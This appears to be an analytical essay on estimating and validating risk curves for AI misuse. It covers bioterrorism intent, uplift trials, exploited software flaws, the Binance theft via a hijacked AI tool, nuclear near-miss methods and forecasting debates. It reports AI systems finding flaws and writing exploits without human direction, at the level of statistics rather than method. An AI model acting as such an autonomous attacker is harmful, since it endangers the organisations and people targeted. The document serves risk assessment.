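Uncertainty about intent changes the estimated risk by a factor of about 100, while the whole AI scenario raises it by a factor of about eight. If intent were ten times lower than Righetti thinks, the annual risk with AI would be 0.14%, slightly below his central estimate without AI. If intent were ten times higher, the risk would be about 14%. The range for deaths in an epidemic is just as wide, from 100,000 to 10 million, but there Righetti could draw on a large literature about natural pandemics.

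He had much less evidence about intent. One estimate, based on past plotters who might have chosen an epidemic if they could, is about 0.01 attempts a year per million graduates. Another, based on public records of attempts to assassinate American presidents, is about 0.1 per million people. He judges that epidemic terrorism is rarer than the recorded assassination attempts, but that the records miss many plots. The experts and superforecasters he surveyed gave estimates from 0.01 to 100 per million graduates. Secrecy makes it hard to choose among these estimates. For example, public reports show about 0.3 incidents a year involving the poison ricin in the United States, but some specialists told him that more than ten people actually have such intentions.

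No trial could narrow this range. Researchers can't ask volunteers to form a plan for mass murder, and at a rate of 0.03 attempts per million graduates per year, they would have to watch about 33 million graduates for a year to expect one attempt. Governments may be able to learn more from unpublished intelligence.

Intent also changes as AI improves. Righetti notes that someone with a 20% chance of success in three months has more reason to try than someone with a 1% chance after a year. A trial that found AI doubled the success rate could understate the rise in risk if easier work also led more people to try. Trials are still useful for comparing two AI systems. If intent and the later inputs are the same for both, they cancel when one risk is divided by the other, so the ratio can be much more certain than either risk.

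### Trials beside benchmarks

In a post for METR (2026), Righetti, who also helped run the Active Site trial, argues that companies need trials because benchmarks can no longer rule out danger. Low scores on written tests were reassuring when AI did worse than biologists, but AI now beats them on most of those tests, and high scores don't show whether a novice could do the work. The Active Site trial's result surprised most specialists. The trial also established how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement.

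After Parry and colleagues told forecasters the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The estimates also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen each other's forecasts too, so the trial may not be the only reason.

Time is a more serious problem for these trials than cost. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between Righetti's figures for two leading biology benchmarks, about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. But the trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and four leading models came out while participants were in the laboratory. Companies usually have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of training to release. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot with novices, also argues that AI changes faster than researchers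 can get approval, run experiments and interpret them. Experts whose discussions the Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarized likewise said that testing was falling behind the models.

Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year, separately from releases, and using them to check the benchmarks that companies run on each model. If a trial shows more uplift than expected, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it still controls. He accepts that this doesn't work when a release can't be reversed, as with a model people have already downloaded, or when a few months of extra risk would be intolerable. A continuous trial, with new participants joining as new models come out, would shorten the gap between a model's release and its trial results.

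The plan depends on benchmark scores tracking human performance between trials. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can handle keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow about 2.4 times in half a year, and RAND's challenges went from nearly impossible to easy in little more than half a year. Evaluators could test the plan by using benchmark scores to predict the uplift in the next trial before it starts. Accurate predictions over several trials would justify relying on benchmarks between trials. If the predictions failed, a company releasing a model between trials would have little basis for saying how much the model helps an attacker.

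## Records of real harm and the problem of validation

Only records of real attacks can show whether better AI has led to more harm, since trials show what volunteers can do with AI's help. Cybersecurity has the fullest records, and AI systems became so much better at hacking in 2026 that any strong link between capability and harm should have started to appear in those records.

### Flaws published and flaws exploited

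Software companies and researchers announce security flaws through a shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each flaw a number. The count for 2026 had passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*), more than twice the total for 2025 (Jørgenrud, 2026, *Antallet kjente sårbarheter har eksplodert*). In September, experts had projected 96,000 for the whole year (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people find and exploit flaws.

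Attackers use only a small fraction of these flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) analyses the security firm VulnCheck's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. VulnCheck added 495 flaws to the list in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of all flaws published in those months. The ratio had been 2.7% in late 2023.

Attacks can increase while the ratio falls, because the number of exploited flaws is the number published multiplied by the ratio. Compared with the previous six months, publication grew by 45% and the ratio fell by about a quarter, so the number of exploited flaws rose by 10%. If the ratio had held steady, the number would have risen by 45%. At a constant ratio of 1.4%, an increase from 50,000 to 100,000 published flaws a year would raise the number of exploited flaws from 700 to 1,400.

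The ratio is also slow to reflect change, because the 495 flaws include many from earlier years and attackers have had little time to use the newest ones. A surge in publication lowers the ratio at once, while any resulting surge in exploitation comes later. Garrity therefore also compares flaws of the same age. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. This is the best evidence that, up to the middle of 2026, the surge in new flaws had not led to a surge in attacks on them.

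Other lists show faster growth. Greig reports Google's count, and VulnCheck (2026) gives VulnCheck's total for 2025. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts additions to the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. For VulnCheck and Google, the last column compares average monthly rates.

| List | Exploited flaws in 2026 | Exploited flaws in 2025 | Increase |
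|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 495 by the end of June | 884 | 12% |
| Google | 141 by the end of August | 127 | 67% |
| CISA | 324 by 27 November | 224 | 45% |

Plotting exploited flaws against AI capability would produce a very different slope for each list, partly because the lists cover different software. A third of VulnCheck's additions were flaws in software for managing websites, such as WordPress plugins. Garrity also thinks that growth in VulnCheck's list since 2024 closely tracks a decision, unrelated to attackers' abilities, by three WordPress security companies to register many more flaws.

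### From flaws to break-ins

None of these lists counts attacks. In February 2026, CISA warned of a flaw in software made by BeyondTrust, which an AI research agent had found without human direction. Greig reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven. In every list, that is one exploited flaw. A rough formula shows what else one would need to know:

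break-ins = flaws exploited × unpatched targets per flaw × chance that attackers break into each target

AI could raise the last two factors without changing the first, and Google's figures suggest that this may be happening. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the number of exploited flaws rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026. Zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch exists, rose only from 8 to 11 a month, so exploited flaws that already had a patch rose from about 2.5 a month to 7. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may find it easier to have a language model compare the software before and after a patch than to discover a new flaw.

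If so, the harm depends on whether defenders install patches before attackers work out what the patches fix. Garrity finds that the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. Some of that fall may be a statistical artifact, because rapid growth in publication makes the average known flaw younger and so lowers the median age at which attackers first use one. On the defenders' side, Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that organizations are taking longer to fix flaws that attackers already exploit.

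Garrity could confirm exploitation for only 14 of 1,061 flaws found by AI, or 1.3%, almost the same rate as for flaws in general. One might expect a higher rate, because *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the flaws found by AI let an attacker run code on the target remotely. With so few confirmed cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%. The sample also consists of flaws that defenders found and announced. Attackers don't register the flaws they find with AI, so the flaws that matter most for a risk curve are the least likely to be in the sample.

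Data on repairs are just as hard to interpret. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines a project in which Anthropic uses AI to look for flaws in widely used software. By 2 November the project had 37,966 findings, far more than had been fixed by either available count. VulnCheck found only 217 marked as fixed in the public part of Anthropic's ledger, while Anthropic (2026) gives 629 as patched on the same date, out of 5,087 it had reported to the software's maintainers.

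VulnCheck also reports that Anthropic had marked about 4% of its findings as duplicates, up from almost none in September. VulnCheck thinks the share rose because other people are finding the same flaws before they are fixed. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, such overlap determines whether extra effort helps attackers or defenders. These duplicates don't show which side benefits, since the other finders were presumably defenders too.

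### The Binance theft

Single large losses raise a different problem. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (*FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, The Record, November 2026). The thieves prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool, according to Futurism's November report on Binance's investigation. The security executive Ori Segal points out that the tool belonged to Binance, and argues that it was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, The Jerusalem Post, November 2026).

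The natural definition of AI's share of the $6.3 billion loss is the loss minus what the same thieves would have been expected to steal if AI had not existed. If they would otherwise have had a 60% chance of finding another way in, AI accounts for 40% of the loss, or about $2.5 billion. If they would certainly have found one, AI accounts for none of it. Investigating the break-in cannot determine that percentage, because it concerns an attack that did not happen. The FBI blamed the same hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, so they could clearly carry out enormous thefts already.

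Dividing the blame among the steps does not help either. If the thieves needed both the interviews and the tool, removing either one would have prevented the whole loss, so each accounts for all $6.3 billion. An analyst who attributed the full amount to every necessary step would count it several times.

It is also unclear where the theft belongs on the horizontal axis. For hacking, that axis normally measures the ability of the attacker's AI, but here the AI belonged to the victim. The damage a hijacked tool can do depends largely on which accounts and systems its owner has connected to it. A fairly weak system with access to the money could be more dangerous than a much more capable one without it. In the notation R(*c*, *z*), much of this loss may come from *z*.

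The theft is also about 60 times as large as SaferAI's estimate of yearly losses, without AI, from ransomware attacks by small gangs on small firms. One theft of that size can dominate a year's figures, so a graph of yearly cryptocurrency theft would rise sharply in 2026 and might fall in 2027 even if attackers' AI kept improving.

### What incident records leave out

The number of recorded incidents is the true number multiplied by the share that people notice and report. If that share rises from 20% to 30%, recorded incidents increase by half even if the true number stays the same. Concern about AI could easily raise the share, since more people are now looking for AI-assisted attacks.

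*OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) shows how much the record of attacks depends on who is monitoring for them. VulnCheck put deliberately vulnerable copies of OpenEMR, a system for storing medical records, on the internet in seven countries. Within 23 days it had recorded over 1,000 attacks from 12 addresses, using eight different flaws, none of which was in CISA's catalogue. Without those decoys, the attacks might have barely appeared in public data.

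Even good records rarely show what AI contributed. Jackson and colleagues report that incident databases often record an event but not the tools the attacker used. The standard catalogues of flaws typically don't record AI's part even when another source has confirmed it. Estimates of damage also vary widely between sources, which makes it hard to compare a model's predictions with past losses. Developers also bias the record when they publicize successes and say less about failures.

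Investigators therefore often must infer AI's role from what attackers leave behind. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists some of the clues, including a made-up severity score and Python code formatted like a textbook example. A more careful criminal would have deleted them, so this method tends to find the least careful users of AI. The criminals' errors here probably interfered with the attack. Such clues also can't show whether attackers would have failed without AI.

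As more attackers use AI, the group that doesn't use it shrinks and eventually disappears. Before then, it also becomes less comparable to the group that does. Suppose gangs that use AI succeed in 12% of their attacks and gangs that don't succeed in 4%. AI seems to have tripled the chance of success. But if the most skilled gangs adopted AI first, and would have succeeded 8% of the time without it, AI has raised their success rate by only half.

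Researchers could use attacks from before 2023 as the baseline instead, but defences, targets and the price of cryptocurrency have all changed since then. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the only way to estimate uplift may be to run trials with recruited participants. But trials cannot measure how many criminals would attempt an attack, which was the largest uncertainty in Righetti's model of bioterrorism.

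### Testing SaferAI's estimates

A natural test of a published risk curve is to compare its estimates with actual losses. SaferAI's specialists estimated the losses from ransomware at the right-hand end of their curve, where AI can reliably do every task in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Researchers can make the comparison when real systems reach that level.

Models are close to that point, if they haven't already reached it. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly every Cybench task given 30 attempts at each. That is not quite the reliability the specialists imagined, but later models are much stronger. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench makes it plausible that the best models can do the BountyBench tasks too, although a score on a different benchmark doesn't prove it. The first step in the test is to run the current models several times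 on every Cybench and BountyBench task, under the same conditions.

The second step is to find losses that match the scenario, which covers only gangs of about ten people who get into small and medium-sized firms through a software flaw. SaferAI's most likely values imply about 128 successful attacks and $21 million in ransoms a year without AI. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated in early 2025 that victims of all ransomware had paid $1.25 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024. If AI tripled the ransoms in SaferAI's scenario, the worldwide total would rise by $42 million. That total fell by about ten times as much from 2023 to 2024, for reasons that had little to do with AI. The test therefore needs records from insurers or incident-response firms that identify the victim's size and how the attackers got in.

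Even with such records, the comparison would be indirect. SaferAI assumed that attackers have full use of the AI system and that defences stay the same. In reality, only some gangs will use the best models, and firms will improve their defences. Suppose AI really does triple the losses caused by a gang that uses it, 60% of gangs do so, and better defences halve everyone's chance of success. Losses will then be

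(0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3) × 0.5 = 1.1

times the baseline. An analyst who saw a 10% rise might conclude that the specialists had greatly exaggerated, though in this example they were exactly right about the effect of AI.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because losses could triple as victims became more willing to pay or report, even if AI made almost no difference. If the forecast matched the total, several errors could still have cancelled out. A very large rise across every type of ransomware would count against the view that AI hardly matters. Flat losses would show that harm had stayed low, but not whether the reason was a weak effect of AI, slow adoption or better defences.

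Comparing losses from several kinds of attack would be more informative than tracking the total. In SaferAI's models, AI at the late-2025 level increased risk most for amateur phishing, while estimated risk fell slightly for espionage and for ransomware against large firms. Better reporting or a general improvement in defence would probably affect many kinds of attack at once, so comparing their growth rates would partly cancel out these effects. If losses from amateur phishing grew much faster than losses from the other attacks, that would support SaferAI's estimates of where AI helps attackers most. If they grew more slowly, there would be a problem with the models or with the assumption that defences had changed by similar amounts everywhere.

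Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and present such comparisons between scenarios as more useful. The test would be most convincing if SaferAI published its expected ranking of the scenarios before anyone had seen the loss figures. It still wouldn't show whether the curve is at the right height, because the ranking stays the same if every estimate is ten times too high.

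The specialists' predictions about individual steps can also be checked. They expected AI to make it much easier to get into a network once it could do tasks of medium difficulty. VulnCheck's count of quickly exploited flaws has held steady at about 200, which does not support that prediction so far. But a gang can break into far more firms through the same flaw, so the steady count is only weak evidence against the prediction. Incident-response firms could provide better evidence by reporting what share of attempted break-ins succeed and how long each step takes.

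### What nuclear engineers learned

Ransomware attacks happen every day, but there are no losses from an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI to compare with a forecast. Jackson and colleagues point out that people cannot show that a model of such events is valid unless the events it is supposed to help them avoid take place.

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem fifty years ago. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, directed by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. Jackson and colleagues call it the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system. A fault tree reverses an event tree, starting from a disaster and working backward through the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Nobody had records of meltdowns at commercial plants, but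 there were records of stuck valves and failed pumps. The study combined these into an estimate that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the study's method was sound but that its error bounds were "greatly understated". The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable.

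Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Because of misleading instrument readings, the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. The study had concluded that small leaks and human error were more important than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had worried about most, so it was a better guide to how an accident might happen than to how often accidents would occur.

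American commercial reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. If the study's figure was right, the chance of a meltdown in that time was only about 2%, which suggests that the figure was too low. But one accident is too few to estimate the true rate precisely. A standard 95% interval for one event in 400 reactor-years runs from about one in 16,000 to one in 70 per reactor-year.

Near misses provided more data. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power, and they noticed the problem in time. After Lewis's group recommended studying such events, the commission started a programme that asks of each one how likely it was, from that point on, to have ended in severe damage. If *p*ᵢ is that chance for near miss *i*, and *T* is the total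 operating time, then

estimated accident rate = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … ) / *T*

The rate of disasters can be estimated from near misses even if no disaster has happened. For example, 40 near misses in 400 reactor-years, each with a 1% chance of ending in disaster, would give a rate of one disaster per 1,000 reactor-years. *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) applied this approach to events from 1969 to 1979 and estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or 34 to 90 times the rate in the *Reactor Safety Study*. The industry's own safety institute thought this estimate was much too high. The near-miss data narrowed the dispute from the whole chain of events to the few steps that had stood between each near miss and an accident.

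AI has near misses too, such as the exploit Google discovered in May 2026, which criminals had planned to use on a large number of victims. Estimating how likely they were to succeed requires judgement, but much less than estimating the chance of such an attack from scratch, since the flaw, the exploit and the intention were all real. In November, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) described a system that attacked patched flaws without human input, which analysts could examine in the same way. The method works only if someone records near misses consistently. Reactor operators have to report theirs to the regulator, but a company that narrowly avoids disaster with an AI system usually has good reasons to keep quiet.

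### Partial checks

Jackson and colleagues suggest several checks for models that nobody can compare with outcomes. The simplest is sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input at a time, as in the table of ranges from Righetti's model. If a large error in an input would hardly change the answer, measuring that input better would help little.

In a model that multiplies its factors, however, a 10% error in any factor causes a 10% error in the result. How important a factor seems then depends entirely on how wide a range the modeller gives it. Someone who is wrongly confident that there are between 9 and 11 gangs will conclude that the number barely matters. Sensitivity analysis also can't reveal a missing scenario, because the model has no input for it.

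Another check is whether different groups of experts rank the factors the same way. One way to rank them is by Shapley values, which divide a total change among its causes. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers from 10 to 20 and triples each attacker's yearly successes from one to three, so total yearly successes rise from 10 to 60. If the number of attackers changes first, it adds 10 successes and the higher success rate adds 40. In the other order, the success rate adds 20 and the number of attackers adds 30. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over the possible orders, which is 20 for the number of attackers and 30 for the success rate.

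If the ranking stays the same when other experts supply the estimates, the model is at least coherent, but the experts may all share a mistake. The ranking also can't be used to check the height of the curve, since multiplying the damage from every attack by ten would leave the ranking unchanged.

Researchers can also validate one component at a time. A modeller could predict how much AI will help novices with a laboratory task, then compare the prediction with a controlled trial before using the result in the model. Forecasters failed a check of this kind when they greatly overestimated how many novices would finish Active Site's tasks. Only this check brings in new facts about the world. But a model with accurate parts can still be inaccurate overall, because small errors in the same direction compound. The trial also doesn't test the connections between the factors, or any factor that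 researchers can't study, such as terrorists' intentions.

Jackson and colleagues put most hope in comparing several models built on different assumptions, as climate scientists do. Agreement between the models should raise confidence in their results, and researchers can use any disagreement to find which assumptions matter. Agreement is less reassuring if the models rely on the same incident reports and the same few specialists, as models of AI risk often do.

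Weather forecasters average their models, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. This works because they can test the models against new weather every day, whereas a decade without a disaster barely helps distinguish a yearly risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5%. If we began with equal weight on two models that gave those estimates, Bayes' rule would raise the weight on the first only from 50% to 53% after that decade.

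### Rival curves through the same data

Toxicologists have long had to estimate parts of a curve that they cannot observe. They usually test a chemical on animals at high doses, because any harm at the low doses people encounter would be too rare to detect. They then fit a curve to the results and use it to estimate the risk at low doses.

In a hypothetical experiment, no untreated animals develop tumours, but 4 of 50 do at a dose of 50 units and 12 of 50 do at 100 units. The table shows three curves fitted to these results. Risk is proportional to the dose in the first curve and to the square of the dose in the second. In the third, there is no risk below 20 units, and risk rises linearly above that dose.

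| Curve | Risk at 50 (observed: 8%) | Risk at 100 (observed: 24%) | Risk at 1 | Risk at 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10.7% | 21.3% | 0.21% | 32% |
| Square of the dose | 6.4% | 25.6% | 0.003% | 58% |
| Threshold at 20 | 8.7% | 23.3% | 0 | 38% |

With only 50 animals in each group, the results fit all three curves. Yet at a dose of one unit, the first curve gives a risk about 80 times as high as the second, and the third gives a risk of zero.

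Enlarging a study improves its ability to detect small risks only slowly. The US National Research Council estimated in *Health Risks from Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (2006) that a dose of 100 millisieverts would cause cancer in about one person in 100, while 42 in 100 would get cancer from other causes. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a study would need about 38,000 people in each group. If a tenth of the dose carries a tenth of the risk, each group would need almost four million. The council judged that a straight line with no threshold fitted the evidence best. The French Academy of Sciences and Academy of Medicine had reviewed much the same evidence in 2005 and doubted that the line holds at low doses. Both sides relied heavily on biology, including how well cells repair damage to their DNA, because counting cancers could not show which view was right.

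An AI risk curve usually has to be extended in the other direction, beyond the most capable systems that exist. The last column of the table shows why that is worse. At one unit, the curves disagree by a large factor, but none of them puts the risk above 0.21%. At 150 units, they range from 32% to 58%. A toxicologist extending a curve to lower doses knows that the added risk reaches zero when the dose does, but nobody has a similar fixed point at the upper end of AI capability.

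People who study AI, however, will see more of their curve, since developers keep releasing stronger systems. Before each release, supporters of rival curves could write down their predictions for a measurable result at the new level, such as uplift in a repeated trial or the share of break-ins that succeed. In the animal experiment, a third group of 50 animals at a dose of 150 would probably distinguish the straight line, which predicts 16 tumours, from the square of the dose, which predicts 29. It would be much less useful for distinguishing the straight line from the threshold, which predicts 19.

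## Showing the uncertainty and deciding what the curve is for

Testing rival curves against each new AI system takes time, and governments and companies have to make decisions before they have the results. To use a risk curve sensibly, they need to know how uncertain it is and which of their decisions depend on the uncertain parts.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

A risk curve can mislead because an AI system is at the wrong point on the horizontal axis, the values in the risk model are wrong, or the risk model has the wrong form. For example, a system that METR measures at 40 hours might have a true time horizon of 17 or 92 hours. There might be 40 ransomware gangs of a certain kind rather than 10. And a formula that holds defences fixed might be wrong because defenders adapt.

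An error in position matters in proportion to the steepness of the curve:

error in risk ≈ slope × error in position

Extra testing is most useful where the curve is steep. If risk rises by one percentage point with each tenfold increase in time horizon, misjudging the horizon by a factor of 2.3 changes the risk estimate by about 0.4 points. If risk rises by 20 points per tenfold increase, the same mistake changes the estimate by about 7 points.

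Analysts usually show uncertainty about a model's parameter values as a shaded band. They use Monte Carlo sampling to calculate thousands of curves, then shade the area that contains, say, 90% of them. Every curve comes from the same formula. If that formula holds defences fixed and assumes better AI can only help attackers, then however wide the band is, no curve in it can rise and then fall like the one in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of hacking.

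In 1954, for example, the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released about two and a half times as much energy as the bomb's designers had predicted, because they had left out reactions involving one form of lithium. More careful measurement of the inputs they had included would not have corrected the error.

Combining several models into one wider band doesn't solve the problem. Suppose five specialists agree that risk will jump from 1% to 11% at one of five levels of capability, but each picks a different level. The average of their curves rises in a straight line, from 3% at the first level to 5%, 7%, 9% and 11%. That average is a fair estimate of the risk at any one level. But someone using it who planned to stop at 5% would expect a warning at 3%, and all five specialists think there will be no warning. A band from 1% to 11% would also hide the jump, while five separate curves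 would show it.

With dozens of models, a graph of every curve would be unreadable. A reasonable compromise is to draw one curve for each shape that would lead to a different decision, and to say how much weight to give each one.

### Medians and means

Estimates of yearly damage often spread over several powers of ten, so analysts commonly assume that the logarithm of the damage follows a bell curve. This is called a lognormal distribution. If σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, then

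mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

When σ is 2, the 90% interval runs from one twenty-seventh of the median to 27 times the median. The upper end is much farther from the median in money than the lower end, and the very large losses raise the mean to about 7.4 times the median. The table shows a hypothetical case in which the median doubles at each level of capability and the uncertainty also grows.

| Level of capability | σ | Median yearly damage | Mean yearly damage |
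|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | $1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 2 | 1.0 | $2 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 3 | 1.5 | $4 billion | $12.3 billion |
| 4 | 2.0 | $8 billion | $59.1 billion |

The median rises eightfold and the mean about 52-fold. A curve of medians therefore understates expected damage, and the gap widens at higher capability levels, which are the ones people most want to know about. SaferAI's estimates for ransomware showed a similar pattern.

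The mean, though, depends heavily on the outcomes with the least evidence behind them. When σ is 2, the worst 5% of outcomes account for about 64% of the mean. Raising σ from 2 to 2.5 triples the mean without changing the median, and few specialists could say which value of σ is right. The lognormal distribution also has no upper limit, so with a large σ it can put weight on losses bigger than the world economy. A curve meant to show expected damage should use the mean, but readers need the median beside it to see how much the mean depends on the extremes.

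Anyone summarizing a survey of experts faces a similar choice, between the median and the mean. If three forecasters put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.3% and 10%, the median is 0.3% and the mean is about 3.5%. The median keeps one careless answer from distorting the result, but it also discards a warning from someone who may know more than the others.

### Allowing for a wrong model

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that a very small calculated risk is only as trustworthy as the calculation. If *X* is the disaster, then

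P(*X*) = P(*X* | model right) × P(model right) + P(*X* | model wrong) × P(model wrong)

Suppose a model puts the risk at one in a million, but has a 1% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The total is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or about eleven in a million. More than 90% of that comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Refining the model until it gives one in a billion would only bring the total down to ten in a million.

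This allowance for model error acts like a floor under the risk curve. It raises the left-hand end, where the model may give tiny risks, and hardly changes the part where the model already gives a risk of 1%. Adding a second model with its own 1% chance of error would lower the floor a great deal if the two failed independently, because both would be wrong only once in 10,000 times. But models that share sources are likely to fail together.

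The 1% and the one in a thousand are judgements, but the formula shows that to accept a total as low as about two in a million, someone would have to be 99.9% sure that the model was right. The *Reactor Safety Study* had far more data on its components than any model of AI risk has, and reviewers still found its error bounds much too narrow.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They start from the idea that a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom. A government that limits the release of AI models because of a forecast therefore has to explain that forecast, unlike someone offering odds on a horse race.

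They consider three ways to justify such a forecast. Insurers can count past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can work out the risk from large asteroids using the frequency of small ones and the physics of impacts, but nobody has such a theory of AI. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster has a good track record.

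Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a forecaster's track record doesn't help with rare events. One forecaster always knows the true probability. A second gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%, so it could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher.

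Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to work on it, and those worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Under one scoring rule, the penalty for giving 0% to something that happens is unlimited, which encourages cautious people to answer high. Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring rules reward an unsure forecaster for reporting the mean of their range, even though the median may be closer to what they believe. That last point is less convincing, because if the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, the chance of the disaster is about 5%. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing it should use that number.

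Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strong when applied to extinction, the only risk it addresses. Much of a ransomware curve concerns events that happen every day, and investigators could settle a dispute over whether there are 10 gangs or 40. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasts of benchmark scores and economic effects.

Their case is weaker when they move from the unreliability of the estimates to what governments should do. They say governments should reject restrictions on AI development because these are likely to increase the risk of extinction. A commenter on the essay pointed out that this is also a confident claim about something they think nobody can estimate. They argue that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom, but that is a political principle, and people who might suffer from a disaster could also demand a justification for leaving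 AI unrestricted.

### Belief and plausibility

A single probability mixes the strength of the evidence for a disaster with how much is unknown. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), by Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, proposes separating the two. Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

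You have seen three of the six sides, and one of them has a star, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The other two don't have one, so up to four of the six sides could, and the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides are like the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. As you look at the hidden sides, Belief and Plausibility move towards each other until they meet at the true probability.

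For a catastrophe, Lohn asks an expert for the strength of the evidence that it will happen (*C*), the strength of the evidence that it won't (*N*), and the share that is ignorance (*I*), which together add up to 1. Then

Belief = *C*, Plausibility = *C* + *I*, and probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

An expert with *C* = 0.25, *N* = 0.75 and no ignorance (*I* = 0) gives a probability of 25%. An expert with *C* = 0.001, *N* = 0.003 and *I* = 0.996 gives the same probability but has hardly any evidence either way. Good research could move an expert from the second set of numbers to the first without changing the probability, so a curve of probabilities would not show the added evidence.

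Separating the numbers can also show what people disagree about. Lohn cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1% and a group of worried experts put it at 25%. Both groups could have a Belief of 0.05% if the sceptics had a lot of evidence against extinction and the worried experts had almost none. Lohn doesn't think the two groups agreed about the evidence for extinction, but without the extra questions nobody could measure how much they disagreed.

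The method gets more complicated when an analyst combines several experts' estimates. Suppose one expert is 15% sure that a catastrophe will happen and another is 20% sure. The result depends on what they mean by the remaining 85% and 80%, and on the rule for handling contradictions. Dempster's rule discards the contradictory combinations and scales up the others, while Yager's rule counts the contradictory ones as ignorance.

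| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Either | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| "It won't happen" | Dempster's | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| "It won't happen" | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Asking the experts would settle the meaning but not which rule to use. Lohn acknowledges that different rules can give strange and conflicting results, and that people have more practice estimating probabilities.

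On a graph, Belief and Plausibility would give two lines, close together where trials have tested existing systems and far apart for more capable ones. The lines would show the uncertainty accurately, but may not be enough for a decision. Suppose a safeguard would certainly prevent a disaster and costs a tenth as much as the disaster would. A government should buy it if the disaster's probability is above 10%. If Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%, the government knows how little anyone knows, but not whether to buy the safeguard. Lohn recommends asking for the probability as well.

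### Numbers that others can correct

SaferAI argues the opposite of Narayanan and Kapoor. Several of its staff, along with Lohn, helped write Jackson and colleagues' paper, which argues that building a quantitative model is useful even before anyone trusts its results. Modellers have to state their assumptions, notice where evidence is missing, and work out which steps of an attack hold attackers back. Other people can also correct a number in a way they can't correct a phrase like "meaningful uplift". If a modeller writes "10 gangs" and the police know of 40, someone can change the number and see how much the result changes.

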